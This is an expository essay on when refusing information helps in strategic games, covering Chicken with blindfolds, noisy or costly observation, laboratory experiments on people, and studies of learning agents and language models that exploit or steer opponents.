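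This resolution works only if the players can enter the worst outcome and leave it again. Two governments in a trade dispute may be able to do that, but two drivers who have crashed can't. The new rules also don't help in every game. Brams identified a second paradox of omniscience, to which six games are vulnerable, and moves and countermoves may not resolve it.

Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, rejects the resolution for what he calls normal games, presumably those in which each player makes a single choice and a payoff table determines the result. He and Brams disagree less than this suggests, because Brams himself says his resolution depends on new rules. Jordan also argues that other divine attributes besides omniscience can be disadvantages in normal games. But he thinks omniscience is an advantage in some cases, such as the paradox of altruism, in which players who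 each try to get the best outcome for the others end up with worse outcomes for everyone. He holds that this couldn't happen to an omniscient player.

### Knowing and being known to respond

The bargainer who benefits from never opening his post and the driver who loses by foreseeing everything know very different amounts, but in both cases the other side decides how to act based on whether it expects them to respond. Ann restrains herself if she expects no response from Bob, and takes what she can if she expects him to give way.

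Like the first caller's look at the card, Bob's foresight in Chicken helps him while it is secret. Suppose he can predict Ann without her knowing, and she still swerves nine times in ten. He goes straight when she swerves and swerves when she goes straight, so his expected payoff rises from −0.1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. If she then learns that he can predict her, she always goes straight, so he swerves and gets −1.

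Foresight doesn't hurt Bob if he can't act on it and Ann knows he can't. Likewise, in the $10 game, reading Ann's claim doesn't hurt Bob if she knows he has already bound himself to $5, because her best claim is then also $5.

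## Does refusing to look protect an agent?

Ann gains from bolting her wheel because Bob will see the bolt and swerve, so Bob might wear a blindfold. This works only if Ann sees the blindfold before she commits, Bob can't take it off, and Ann is confident that he isn't peeking. Even then, the blindfold takes away Ann's certainty of winning but doesn't make Bob the winner.

### What the blindfold changes

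Suppose Bob ties on his blindfold before the start, while Ann watches and both steering wheels are still free. She can still bolt hers, but he won't see it, so bolting is now just another way of going straight. The sequential game has turned back into the simultaneous one, with its three equilibria:

| | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob can see, and Ann bolts her wheel** | +1 | −1 |
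| **Bob is blindfolded, and both expect Ann to go straight** | +1 | −1 |
| **Bob is blindfolded, and both randomise** | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Bob is blindfolded, and both expect him to go straight** | −1 | +1 |

In equilibrium, Bob gets at least −1 by wearing the blindfold, which is what he would get by looking, but he may not get more. If Ann is known for never swerving, he will expect her to go straight, and his best response is to swerve. But Ann can no longer count on getting +1, as she could when Bob could see. Now she should go straight only if she is at least 90 per cent sure that he will swerve, and she can't make herself any surer by bolting her wheel.

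The blindfold also puts Bob at risk, because he has to guess what Ann will do instead of seeing her go straight and swerving in time. If each driver thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the other will go straight, each expects a payoff of 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so they both go straight and crash.

Ann can still see Bob when he is blindfolded. Like Schelling's bargainer who can't receive messages, he can send one by bolting his wheel where she can see it. He could have done the same without a blindfold if he had been quick enough, but the blindfold removes Ann's reason to bolt first.

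### Keeping it on and proving it

Suppose Bob can take off his blindfold whenever he likes. If Ann bolts her wheel and sounds her horn, he does better to look and swerve than to keep randomising. She can foresee this, so a blindfold he can remove doesn't deter her from bolting the wheel. To deter her, it has to stay on until his last chance to swerve has passed.

Secret peeking is harder to rule out. Like secret foresight, it raises Bob's expected payoff from −0.1 to 0.8 as long as Ann doesn't suspect it. If peeking is free and Ann can't detect it, it never makes Bob worse off, so she should expect him to peek, and she should go straight. His promise not to peek is no more credible than the first caller's promise to forget the card.

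Ann may be unsure whether Bob can see through the cloth. Suppose she thinks he can with probability p. If he can see, he swerves when she goes straight and goes straight when she swerves. If he can't, he goes straight with probability b. Her expected payoffs are then

going straight: 1 − 11(1 − p)b

swerving: −p − (1 − p)b

If Ann is certain the blindfold works (p = 0), she is indifferent between going straight and swerving when Bob's chance of going straight blind, b, is 0.1, as in the ordinary mixed equilibrium. If she thinks the blindfold is as likely to fail as to work (p = 0.5), she is indifferent when b is 0.3, so Bob has to go straight three times as often when he can't see to stop her from preferring to go straight. If p is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent, she prefers to go straight even if he would certainly do so blind.

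*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) analyses a market in which the leader knows the probability that the follower will see his output, but not whether she does. In the paper's example, the leader behaves as if nobody could see his output when this probability is below two-thirds, and uses his first-mover advantage when it is above three-quarters. In between, he randomises, and a follower who can see his output earns 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for one who can't. As in Chicken, a follower benefits from seeing if the leader doesn't know that she can.

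Bob can prove that he has seen Ann's wheel by describing it, but he has no similar way to prove that he hasn't. He needs a device that Ann can inspect and that would have prevented him from seeing the wheel. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used such a device in a laboratory. Leaders wrote their moves on stickers and stuck them inside envelopes. The experimenters wrote a report of each move on the outside, sometimes a false one, and sealed the envelope. Followers had to write down their own moves before opening the envelopes. The experimenters had no stake in the game and controlled the only source of information.

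Two drivers on a road have no such referee. Even if Ann believes that Bob can't see, he might still hear about her bolt over the phone or from a friend in the back seat. Ann also has a reason to tell him, since the bolt works only if he knows about it. The blindfold is therefore convincing only if Bob can neither receive her messages nor find out for himself.

Suspicion can encourage looking. Pavan and Tirole (2022), in *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition*, study games in which players can give up some payoff to spy on what others know, and have a stronger reason to do so when the others expect it. In some games where players choose how much to learn, this kind of reinforcement creates two equilibria, and the players would be better off in the one with less learning. Pavan and Tirole call this a cognitive trap. In Chicken, suspicion discourages looking. A peek is worth 0.9 to Bob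 if Ann doesn't suspect it, but nothing if she is sure of it, because he then knows without looking that she will go straight.

### The blindfold with a scanner

A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's post proposed the blindfold, arguing that a commitment is useless unless its maker can credibly communicate it, and that other agents can commit to not observing it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw away the steering wheel. The reader then suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps to tell the blindfolded driver whether the other car has swerved, which seemed an even stronger strategy. If both drivers use a blindfold and scanner, they are back in the original game of Chicken, but still have no reason to remove their steering wheels.

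Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold. Whether a driver is better off with the scanner depends on what each driver expects of the other, so drivers who misjudge those expectations can still crash. The reader answered that the scanner only provides more data, which may help to avoid a crash, and that going without one helps only if the other driver knows the driver has no scanner.

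The payoffs show that each of them is right about a different case. Suppose Ann has only a blindfold, and Bob has a scanner that lets him see what she has done in time to react. If Ann knows about the scanner, Bob is a follower again and gets −1. If she doesn't, the scanner is another way of peeking, and he gains from it.

If both drivers have scanners, the result depends on how quickly they can turn. A scanner can't distinguish a bolted wheel from a stubborn driver, so Ann gains nothing from the bolt if they both reach their last chance to swerve at the same moment. But if she drives a heavy lorry that takes three seconds to turn and Bob's car takes one, then two seconds before the crash she can no longer swerve and he still can. If he knows this and his scanner shows that she hasn't swerved, he has to give way, just as he would if she had bolted her wheel. So the reader's claim about two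 scanners holds only when both drivers reach their last chance to swerve at the same moment.

Kokotajlo also argued that an agent that refuses to look can still be seen by the other agent. Refusing to look is therefore a commitment in itself. The agent binds itself to act on its prior beliefs, without learning what the other agent has done, in the hope that the other agent will notice and adjust. In Chicken, for example, a blindfolded Bob can't revise his decision, and he benefits only if the blindfold changes what Ann does.

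Ann and Bob are therefore racing to act first again. Bob has to put on his blindfold before Ann bolts her wheel, and she has a reason to bolt it before he can. If they act at the same moment, she is committed to going straight against a driver who can't see that she is committed. If he then goes straight one time in ten, his expected payoff is −1.9 and hers is −0.1.

Kokotajlo is right that the race continues, but it is much safer if the drivers only cover their eyes, provided that their beliefs about each other are roughly correct. Two drivers who have both bolted their wheels straight get −10 each, whereas two who are both blindfolded and play the mixed equilibrium expect −0.1 each.

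Ann can also refuse to look. If she bolts her wheel without checking whether Bob is wearing a blindfold, he can't influence her by wearing one. If he can predict that she will do this, swerving is still his best response. The reader suggested that an agent could also choose not to simulate the other agent, which would limit what it learns by thinking.

### Blurred and costly views

Economists have mostly studied milder limits on observation than a complete refusal to look. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a follower who sees the leader's move with occasional errors. He found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first in pure-strategy equilibria, where no player randomises.

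The two firms from the earlier example show why. To keep the calculation short, suppose the first firm can make only 4 or 6 units and the second only 4 or 3. Their profits are:

| | Second firm makes 4 | Second firm makes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm makes 4** | 16, 16 | 20, 15 |
| **First firm makes 6** | 12, 8 | 18, 9 |

The first firm earns more by making 4 than by making 6, whatever the second firm does, so both make 4 if neither sees the other's output. The first firm makes 6 only if the second will see this and respond with 3.

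Now suppose the second firm gets a report of the first firm's output that is wrong one time in a hundred. Is there still a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the first firm makes 6?

1. In such an equilibrium, the second firm correctly expects the first firm to make 6.
2. If the report says 4, the second firm therefore treats it as one of the occasional errors.
3. The second firm makes 3 whatever the report says.
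4. The first firm can then cut its output to 4 without affecting the second firm's output, and earn 20 instead of 18.

If the second firm expects the first to make 4, it ignores the reports and makes 4 itself. The first firm then has no reason to switch, because making 6 would earn it 12 instead of 16. This is the only pure-strategy equilibrium, and its outcome is the same as if the second firm saw nothing. This holds however rarely the reports are wrong, even if the error rate is one in a million.

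Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's result depends on excluding mixed strategies. They proved that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

In this equilibrium, the first firm makes 6 units 99 per cent of the time and 4 units 1 per cent of the time. A report of 4 is then equally likely to be true or false, because a low output and an error have the same probability. After such a report, the second firm expects to earn 12 whether it makes 4 or 3, so it can randomise. If it makes 4 about 51 per cent of the time after a report of 4, and always makes 3 after a report of 6, the first firm expects about 17.97 from either output, nearly the 18 it would earn if the second firm could see its output perfectly.

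There is also a third equilibrium, in which the first firm makes 6 only 1 per cent of the time. Using a computer to find every equilibrium of Bagwell's own example, Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found the same pattern. The equilibrium in which the leader usually commits exists there as long as the report is right at least three times in four. (It also exists if the report is wrong at least three times in four, since the follower can then simply reverse it.)

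*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) considers a follower who can see the leader's move perfectly, but only by paying a fee. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, she already knows what the leader will do, so she never pays. The leader then has no reason to choose his move to influence her, and he loses the advantage of moving first, however small the fee is.

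But Vardy also found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the whole advantage when the fee is low enough. Suppose the second firm can buy a perfect report for 0.1. The first firm makes 6 nine times in ten and 4 otherwise. The second firm buys the report half the time and makes 3 when it hasn't bought one. One time in ten, the report would show an output of 4 and let the second firm earn 16 instead of 15, so on average it is worth exactly its price. The first firm earns 18 by making 6, and the same on average by making 4, because the second firm then makes 4 half the time and 3 the other half.

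Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that Vardy's game is equivalent to one in which the follower decides at the start whether to look, but the leader can't see her decision. The game therefore models secretly refusing to look. This may leave the leader's advantage fully intact, because he can respond only to how likely she is to look, not to her actual choice.

### Why Chicken is different

In Bagwell's game, the leader's favourite outcome depends on the follower seeing his move, because if the second firm were going to produce 3 anyway, the first would rather produce 4 than 6. In Chicken, by contrast, Ann wants to go straight if Bob is going to swerve anyway, so her favourite outcome is already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It remains one even if Bob sees her move imperfectly or not at all.

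Noise instead restores the other equilibria. When Bob sees perfectly, he can't credibly plan to go straight whatever Ann does, because going straight after seeing her bolt would give him −10 rather than −1. With slight noise, he can keep to that plan if he is certain she will swerve, since he will then dismiss any sign of a bolt as an error. If she knows he will go straight regardless, she swerves.

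Occasional errors in reading Ann's wheel would protect Bob only if he were almost certain beforehand that she would swerve. Suppose he misreads the wheel one time in a hundred, and that before looking he thinks she will go straight with probability a. After he sees what looks like a bolted wheel, the odds that she is going straight are 99a to 1 − a. He should swerve if those odds are better than 1 to 9, which happens when a is above 1 in 892. So if Bob had even a slight doubt that Ann would swerve, a fairly clear view of her wheel will make him give way.

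Vardy's fee also measures how hard peeking must be. In the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise, a secret peek is worth 0.9 to Bob. If the fee is lower than that, Bob will peek, Ann will go straight, and the equilibrium no longer holds. The remaining equilibria give Ann either +1 or −1. The even-handed outcome is possible only if the fee is above 0.9 and Ann knows it.

### Which equilibrium should a follower expect?

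Van Damme and Hurkens combined elements of earlier theories of how rational players choose among equilibria into a method that selects the mixed equilibrium that favours the leader. But players who learn from experience may reach a different equilibrium. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Oechssler and Schlag (2001) analysed Bagwell's example under many models of evolution and learning and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

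The results of Huck and Müller's experiment mostly favoured the leader. Participants played a game like Bagwell's for five rounds, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each level of noise. In the last round, 19 of the 20 leaders chose the committing move when reports were wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 14 did when reports were wrong 10 per cent of the time. Five rounds is a short test of what players would eventually learn, but these players were clearly not converging on Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium.

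Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's explanation is that a follower ignores a noisy report, or refuses to pay for an accurate one, only if she is certain what the leader has done. Real followers are unsure of the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so the information is useful to them. The leader can expect them to use it, which makes his commitment valuable again.

This fits the results of Morgan and Vardy (2007), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*. If the follower can pay to see only how much effort the leader made, his advantage disappears whatever the fee. If she can pay to see only how effective that effort was, his advantage survives when the fee is small. She may be able to predict his effort, but she has more reason to check how effective it was if that also depends on luck.

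In some games, no mixed equilibrium preserves the leader's advantage. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, a small cost of looking gives both players the same payoffs as if the leader's move were invisible. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute this to the continuous range of moves in these games (any output, for example, instead of just 4 or 6), which rules out mixed equilibria under certain conditions. But Morgan and Vardy also find that the leader's advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational, because followers have a reason to look when leaders sometimes make mistakes.

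Bob therefore can't rely on a poor view or a small fee to protect him. If he is at all unsure what Ann will do, he will want to look, and she will expect him to. A blindfold that he can't remove and Ann can see protects him better, because she knows he can't look even if he wants to.

### Avoiding temptation and leaks

People sometimes refuse information for other strategic reasons. In the envelope game, a player avoids finding out how much she could gain by cheating. Suppose Ann and Bob are business partners, and the future of the partnership is worth 10 to Ann. Every month she receives an envelope containing a note of how much she could gain by cheating Bob, which would end the partnership. Nine times in ten the amount is 2, and one time in ten it is 30, so the average is 4.8.

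If Ann opens the envelopes, she will cheat when she finds a 30. Bob earns 1 in an honest month and loses 50 if she cheats, so he expects to lose 4.1 in any month she opens one, and he would rather leave. But if he can see that she never opens them, he can safely stay, because she wouldn't give up 10 for an average of 4.8. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the idea to a game played only once, in which Ann can't be worried about losing future business. In that game, she will cooperate without looking only if cooperation benefits her on average.

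Ann's sealed envelope and Bob's blindfold both work only if the other player can see them. The envelope hides Ann's own temptation from her, and keeping it sealed benefits both partners, so Bob has every reason to help her do that and to accept good evidence that she has. In Chicken, the blindfold hides Ann's commitment from Bob. She would prefer him to see it, so he can't count on her to help him stay blindfolded.

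Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Strategic Information Asceticism*, describe another case, in which a decision maker doesn't gather information she would like to have because others could obtain it through monitoring, leaks or compulsory disclosure and use it against her. For example, if a market test is worth 5 to a firm, but the firm would lose 20 if a competitor got the results, it should skip the test when the chance of a leak is above one in four.

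Allenbach and Zeckhauser argue that Apple tightly limited outside market testing before the first iPhone for this reason, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT suddenly instead of testing it more extensively. In their account, both companies gave up some quality to preserve the surprise. They distinguish this behaviour from strategic ignorance. Bob's blindfold helps him only if Ann knows about it, but a company that skips a test doesn't have to prove this to its competitors, because they can't obtain results that don't exist.

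## Do people and AI systems behave as the argument says?

Bob's blindfold helps him only if he realises that it will and Ann behaves differently when she sees it. Economists have tested both conditions on people playing for money. AI researchers have mostly studied another part of the argument, namely whether an agent that adapts to its opponent ends up doing what the opponent wants.

### Choosing not to see a claim

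Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, had 254 people at the University of Copenhagen play the demand game. They had 100 points to share, worth about $3.60. One player, the claimant, claimed first, and the other, the responder, claimed second. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner. After every round, both players found out what the other had claimed and whether the responder had looked. Each participant played one of four versions:

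1. In the open version (72 people), the responder first decided whether to see the claim and couldn't change this decision. The claimant learned of it before claiming.
2. In the secret version (44 people), the responder made the same decision at the same point, but the claimant didn't learn of it until the round was over.
3. In the late version (64 people), the responder decided whether to look after the claimant had claimed.
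4. In the control version (74 people), the responder always saw the claim.

If everyone cares only about money, and players who can't see each other's claims split the points evenly, responders should refuse to look in the open version. They should look in the secret and late versions, because refusing there can't influence the other player's claim.

In the open version, fewer than 40 per cent of responders refused at first, but more than 85 per cent did towards the end. Refusals averaged 70.7 per cent over all rounds, compared with 18.2 per cent in the secret version and 11.2 per cent in the late one.

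Claimants responded strongly to an open refusal. About 90 per cent of them then claimed exactly 50, and the responders did so almost as often. Here are the average claims and earnings:

| | Claimant's claim | Claimant earned | Responder earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open version, responder refused** | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| **Open version, responder looked** | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| **Secret version, responder refused** | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
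| **Secret version, responder looked** | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| **Control version** | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 |

As the theory predicts, responders who openly refused to look earned about 15 points more than those who openly looked, while those who secretly refused earned about 12 points less than those who secretly looked. The secret refusers claimed 49 on average, which often clashed with the claimant's request for more than half.

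The responders chose whether to look, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who refuses to look. But even with the lookers included, responders in the open version earned about 41.9 points on average, compared with 34.6 in the control version.

### Why responders learned slowly

The share of responders refusing in the open version rose by about 3.5 percentage points per round, though some still chose to look in the last round. Poulsen and Roos found that responders were more likely to refuse if they had refused in the previous round, and if refusing had paid them well so far. They found weaker evidence that responders also learned to refuse from poor results after looking.

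*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier paper on the same experiment, attributes the slow start to an "information is good" bias. Information usually helps in everyday decisions, so people come to the laboratory expecting it to help there too, and have to unlearn this. The bias would also explain why most responders in the secret and late versions chose correctly from the start.

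Another possible explanation is that the open version requires harder reasoning. A responder in the late version only has to see that knowing a claim makes it easier to answer. In the open version, she has to work out how the claimant will react to her decision and what she would then do. These explanations are hard to separate in this experiment, because the reasoning was also easier in the versions where looking was right.

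People may learn even more slowly in complicated games. Poulsen and Roos contrast their result with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in which two firms could choose their output early or late. Choosing early was best whatever the other firm did, but many participants waited, and the share who waited fell only slowly. One explanation is that they had to learn how output affected profits as well as why waiting was a mistake.

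### Responders who would not give way

These experiments support the idea that open ignorance can be an advantage, but they also show that people don't always choose the response that earns them the most points. If a responder could see the claim and always chose that way, a claimant would have asked for at least 99 points. Claimants in the control version asked for about 60 on average, and they had good reason to be cautious. When they asked for 65, about 22 per cent of responders claimed more than the remaining 35, so both players got nothing. The share was 32 per cent for a claim of 70, 35 per cent for 75, and 70 per cent for 80.

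At those rates, a claim of 65 earns 0.78 × 65, or about 51 points on average. Claims of 70 and 75 earn about 48 and 49, and a claim of 80 earns only 24. A claimant who was sure to get 50 by asking for half would therefore have gained almost nothing by asking for more.

Poulsen and Roos attribute the responders' behaviour to concerns about fairness and reciprocity. They compare it to behaviour in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Partners changed at random, so reputation probably explains little of the responders' behaviour.

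This willingness to lose money changed the effect of refusing to look. In theory, refusing moves points from the claimant to the responder. In the open version, claimants earned almost the same whether the responder looked (45.9 points) or refused (46.1). Responders gained from refusing almost entirely because there were fewer clashes. The two players together earned 92.4 points when the responder refused and 77.1 when she looked.

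Some responders may also have refused to look partly out of fairness. Poulsen accepts that a responder who wants an equal split has an extra reason to refuse, but argues that the responder must still have understood that refusing would lead to that split.

The demand game also suits a blindfold, because an even split is the obvious thing to try when neither player can see the other's demand. Chicken has no equally obvious choice, so the experiment doesn't show that blindfolded drivers would do as well.

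According to Poulsen and Roos, Poulsen and Tan (2007) tested whether people in the ultimatum game seek useful information, not whether they avoid harmful information. In the main version, the responder committed to the smallest offer she would accept, while the proposer decided whether to look at it. She didn't know his decision when she chose her figure, so looking could only help a proposer who wanted money. If she had known beforehand that he would look, she could have demanded nearly everything, and he would have had a reason to openly refuse to look. In a test of strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining, the responder would have to know the proposer's decision before choosing her figure.

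### Refusing to learn which game it is

The responders in the Copenhagen experiment could avoid learning about another player's move. *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025) tested whether people avoid facts about the game itself. Pairs of participants saw two games, and each participant chose whether to find out, at no cost, which one they would play. The other player learned of this choice before the game began.

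The experiment had three settings, in which the players had common interests in both games, conflicting interests in both, or common interests in one and conflicting interests in the other. Kandel and colleagues report that participants understood that information could harm them, and in particular that giving it up could lead the other player to cooperate more. Participants gave it up about as often as the theory predicts for rational players.

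In Osborne's game, for example, if Player 2 could openly refuse to learn the state, Player 1 would trust her again and both would benefit.

Kandel and colleagues compared the choices the same people made in different settings, and also the choices of different people in each setting. The first comparison can show whether a person adjusts to the setting. The second guards against the possibility that people treat the settings differently only because they have seen them side by side.

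Some people avoid learning whether their choices hurt someone so that they can be selfish with a clear conscience. Neither experiment is about this behavior, since its motive doesn't depend on how anyone else responds.

### How an adaptive algorithm gives way

Many algorithms learn to play a game by repeating whatever has worked best. A common standard for them is "no regret", which means that over a long match, the algorithm's average payoff is almost as good as if it had always played its single best action against the moves its opponent actually made. This standard doesn't account for the fact that the opponent may have chosen those moves to influence what the algorithm would learn.

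Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that, under mild conditions, a player facing such an algorithm can earn on average at least about as much as a leader whose commitment the algorithm could see. If the algorithm has only two actions, as in Chicken, the player can't earn more than that. If it has more than two, the player can do better against some common no-regret algorithms.

Chicken shows how this works with a simpler learner. Suppose Bob always makes the best response to how often Ann has gone straight so far, which means he swerves if she has done so in more than one round in ten. After 90 rounds in which she swerved and he went straight, she decides to go straight every time from then on. He keeps going straight until her rate passes one in ten, so they crash up to 11 times. After that, he swerves in every round.

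Each crash leaves Ann 9 worse off than swerving would have, 99 in total. In every later round she gets +1 instead of −1, so she recovers her losses in 50 rounds and comes out ahead after that. Because Bob learns from past rounds and Ann knows it, she can get this result without bolting her wheel or sending him a message.

Being unable to observe the other player wouldn't help this kind of learner much. Even if Bob couldn't see Ann's car, he would still feel the crashes, and an algorithm that learns only from its own payoffs would start to swerve too. To keep others from manipulating it, the algorithm would have to limit how much its payoffs can change its behaviour, which is a form of commitment rather than ignorance.

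### Extortion between trained agents

More recent experiments have tested this idea on neural networks, often in the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version of that game, each player either cooperates, giving up 1 point so that the other player gets 2, or defects, giving up nothing. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point, and if both defect, neither gains anything. In a single round, each player is better off defecting, no matter what the other does.

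When the game repeats, one player can extort the other. Suppose Ann never cooperates after a round in which Bob defected, and cooperates 60% of the time after a round in which he cooperated. Each time Bob cooperates, he loses 1 point but gains an average of 1.2 points (0.6 × 2) in the next round. Over a long match, his best response is to cooperate every time. He then gains an average of 0.2 points a round, while Ann gains 1.4.

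Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models to play 100-round matches. A sequence model predicts what comes next from what came before, as a language model does with text. Half of each agent's matches were against another learning agent. The other half were against opponents with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to infer from the play what kind of opponent they faced.

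Agents that trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues repeated the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent against only the simple opponents. It learned to work out an opponent's rule during a match and switch to the best response. It did this by using the record of earlier rounds, without any change to its network.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking more than an equal share by exploiting the way it adapted.
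3. They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within matches and then over the course of training, until both were largely cooperating.

The second stage supports the claim that adaptive agents can be exploited. The frozen agent is a fairly good model of a best-responder, because it works out what its opponent is doing and responds to that without modelling the opponent's reasons. It also couldn't learn from being exploited. A language model released with fixed weights may be in the same position if others can practise against it at length.

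The third stage shows that exploitability can lead to a good outcome when both agents are exploitable, but this probably depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that each push the other to give way can end up cooperating, which benefits both. In Chicken, two drivers who each try to force the other to swerve may crash. Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma, so their results don't show what similar agents would do in Chicken.

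Weis and colleagues found that when agents were told at the start of each match who they were playing, they ended up defecting against each other, which looks like evidence that information can hurt. The same happened when the agents trained only against other learning agents. According to Weis and colleagues, the agents in both cases had no need to learn how to work out an opponent's strategy during a match, so they never developed the kind of adaptation that makes mutual pressure effective.

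The agents were therefore worse off with the extra information, but this wasn't strategic ignorance, since they hadn't chosen to go without it. The information also harmed them by changing what they learned throughout training, whereas in Chicken, seeing Ann's wheel harms Bob even if his way of making decisions stays the same.

### Steering language models

Language models can also learn to influence how their opponents learn. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura et al., 2025) introduces ShapeLLM, a method that trains them to do this. Such methods reward an agent for its results over several of the opponent's learning updates, rather than for a single match. The agent can then learn to accept a loss now if this will change the opponent's behaviour to its advantage.

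The trained models steered their opponents towards outcomes that favoured the models in repeated versions of Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and Matching Pennies (one player wins if two coins match, and the other wins if they don't). In two cooperative games, the models steered their opponents towards outcomes that were better for both players. One of these was the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting together but each can play safe by hunting alone.

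The result for Chicken is the closest of these to the original argument, because a language model yields to another that has learned to exploit the first model's adaptation. But this happens gradually over many rounds, so the result doesn't show what a model would do if it saw a single irrevocable commitment and had one chance to respond.

Computer programs can make commitments of that kind very visible. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other's code before they act. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests whether language models can understand such programs and predict what they will do, and reports that they can understand strategic code. If so, a language model could receive and understand a commitment written in code, which would meet two of Schelling's conditions for a successful threat. A player could also commit to ignorance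 by submitting a program that never reads the other programs' code, and others could verify this by reading the program.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that several recent studies found that language models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. They tested ways of sustaining cooperation, including repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts.

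However, how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show whether it would give in to a threat. A selfish best-responder defects in a single prisoner's dilemma, but in a game of chicken it swerves when it sees that the other driver's wheel is bolted. So the finding that stronger models cooperate less doesn't mean that they are harder to exploit.

### Training and decision theory

How a model responds to commitments may also depend on how its developers train it. The 2026 post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. In the experiment, Kimi played one-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In one, Kimi plays one of two stallholders at a fair who each choose whether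 to hold or slash their price, and the other stallholder is the same model reading the same instructions.

Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because an agent's choice can't affect what its copy does. Evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the rest of the situation, usually recommends cooperating, since a copy will probably make the same choice.

For each prompt, the experimenters generated 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the others. They reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it, in proportion to the difference. If nine in ten answers in a large group cooperate, a cooperating answer scores 0.8 on average and a defecting answer scores 1.8. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though every copy would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

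The training also changed the opinions Kimi expressed. When the experimenters asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as before the training. They gave it 130 questions from DTBench, a test of attitudes to decision theory. On 24 of them, its answer changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and on 2 it changed the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the change went beyond the situations it had trained on.

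A proof by Bell and colleagues (2021), cited in the post, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It shows that, in certain settings of this kind, some reinforcement-learning agents can settle only on behaviour that is characteristic of causal decision theory. A commenter on the post explained that such training improves an agent's behaviour as if its copies' behaviour were fixed. Bob likewise treats Ann's bolted wheel as fixed and looks for his best response.

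Still, the experiment doesn't show that Kimi became more likely to give in to threats. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, Bob should swerve once he has seen the bolt, because going straight would then certainly cause a crash. Finding out whether a model would refuse to give in requires testing whether it is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that looked best from its earlier beliefs even after learning things that make another action look better. One of DTBench's developers commented that they would like to add this to the test, but that it isn't currently a priority.

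Some indirect evidence suggests that the training matters here. When Kimi's answers to the open question rejected causal decision theory, they usually favored updateless decision theory or the related functional decision theory. These theories are the most likely to support refusing a threat, so a model that moves away from them might become easier to exploit. But a model's answers about decision theory may be a poor guide to its behavior. One commenter thought that models simply give the answer they expect the user to want.

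The experimenters designed the training to make the effect easy to find. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on such close copies of the twin prisoner's dilemma, and that the pressure towards causal decision theory may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents. A company could also reward a group of copies for their total score, which would favour cooperation. The post reports that two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chose functional decision theory every time in 100 trials, so their training doesn't seem to have given them the opinions that Kimi acquired.

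### Predicting another model

The argument also assumes that agents can learn about each other's commitments by thinking, so it matters how predictable AI systems are. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. Families of models differed greatly, and the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on some of them. A method that used 5 to 10 test scenarios per model explained 51 per cent of the variation in behaviour in new scenarios on average, and 70 per cent at best.

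These figures measure how well a statistical method predicts a model, rather than how well one model predicts another. They also don't translate directly into the chance of predicting a single choice correctly. In Chicken, Ann needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that Bob will both notice her bolt and swerve, and she can't work out from an average fit of 51 per cent whether she can be that sure.

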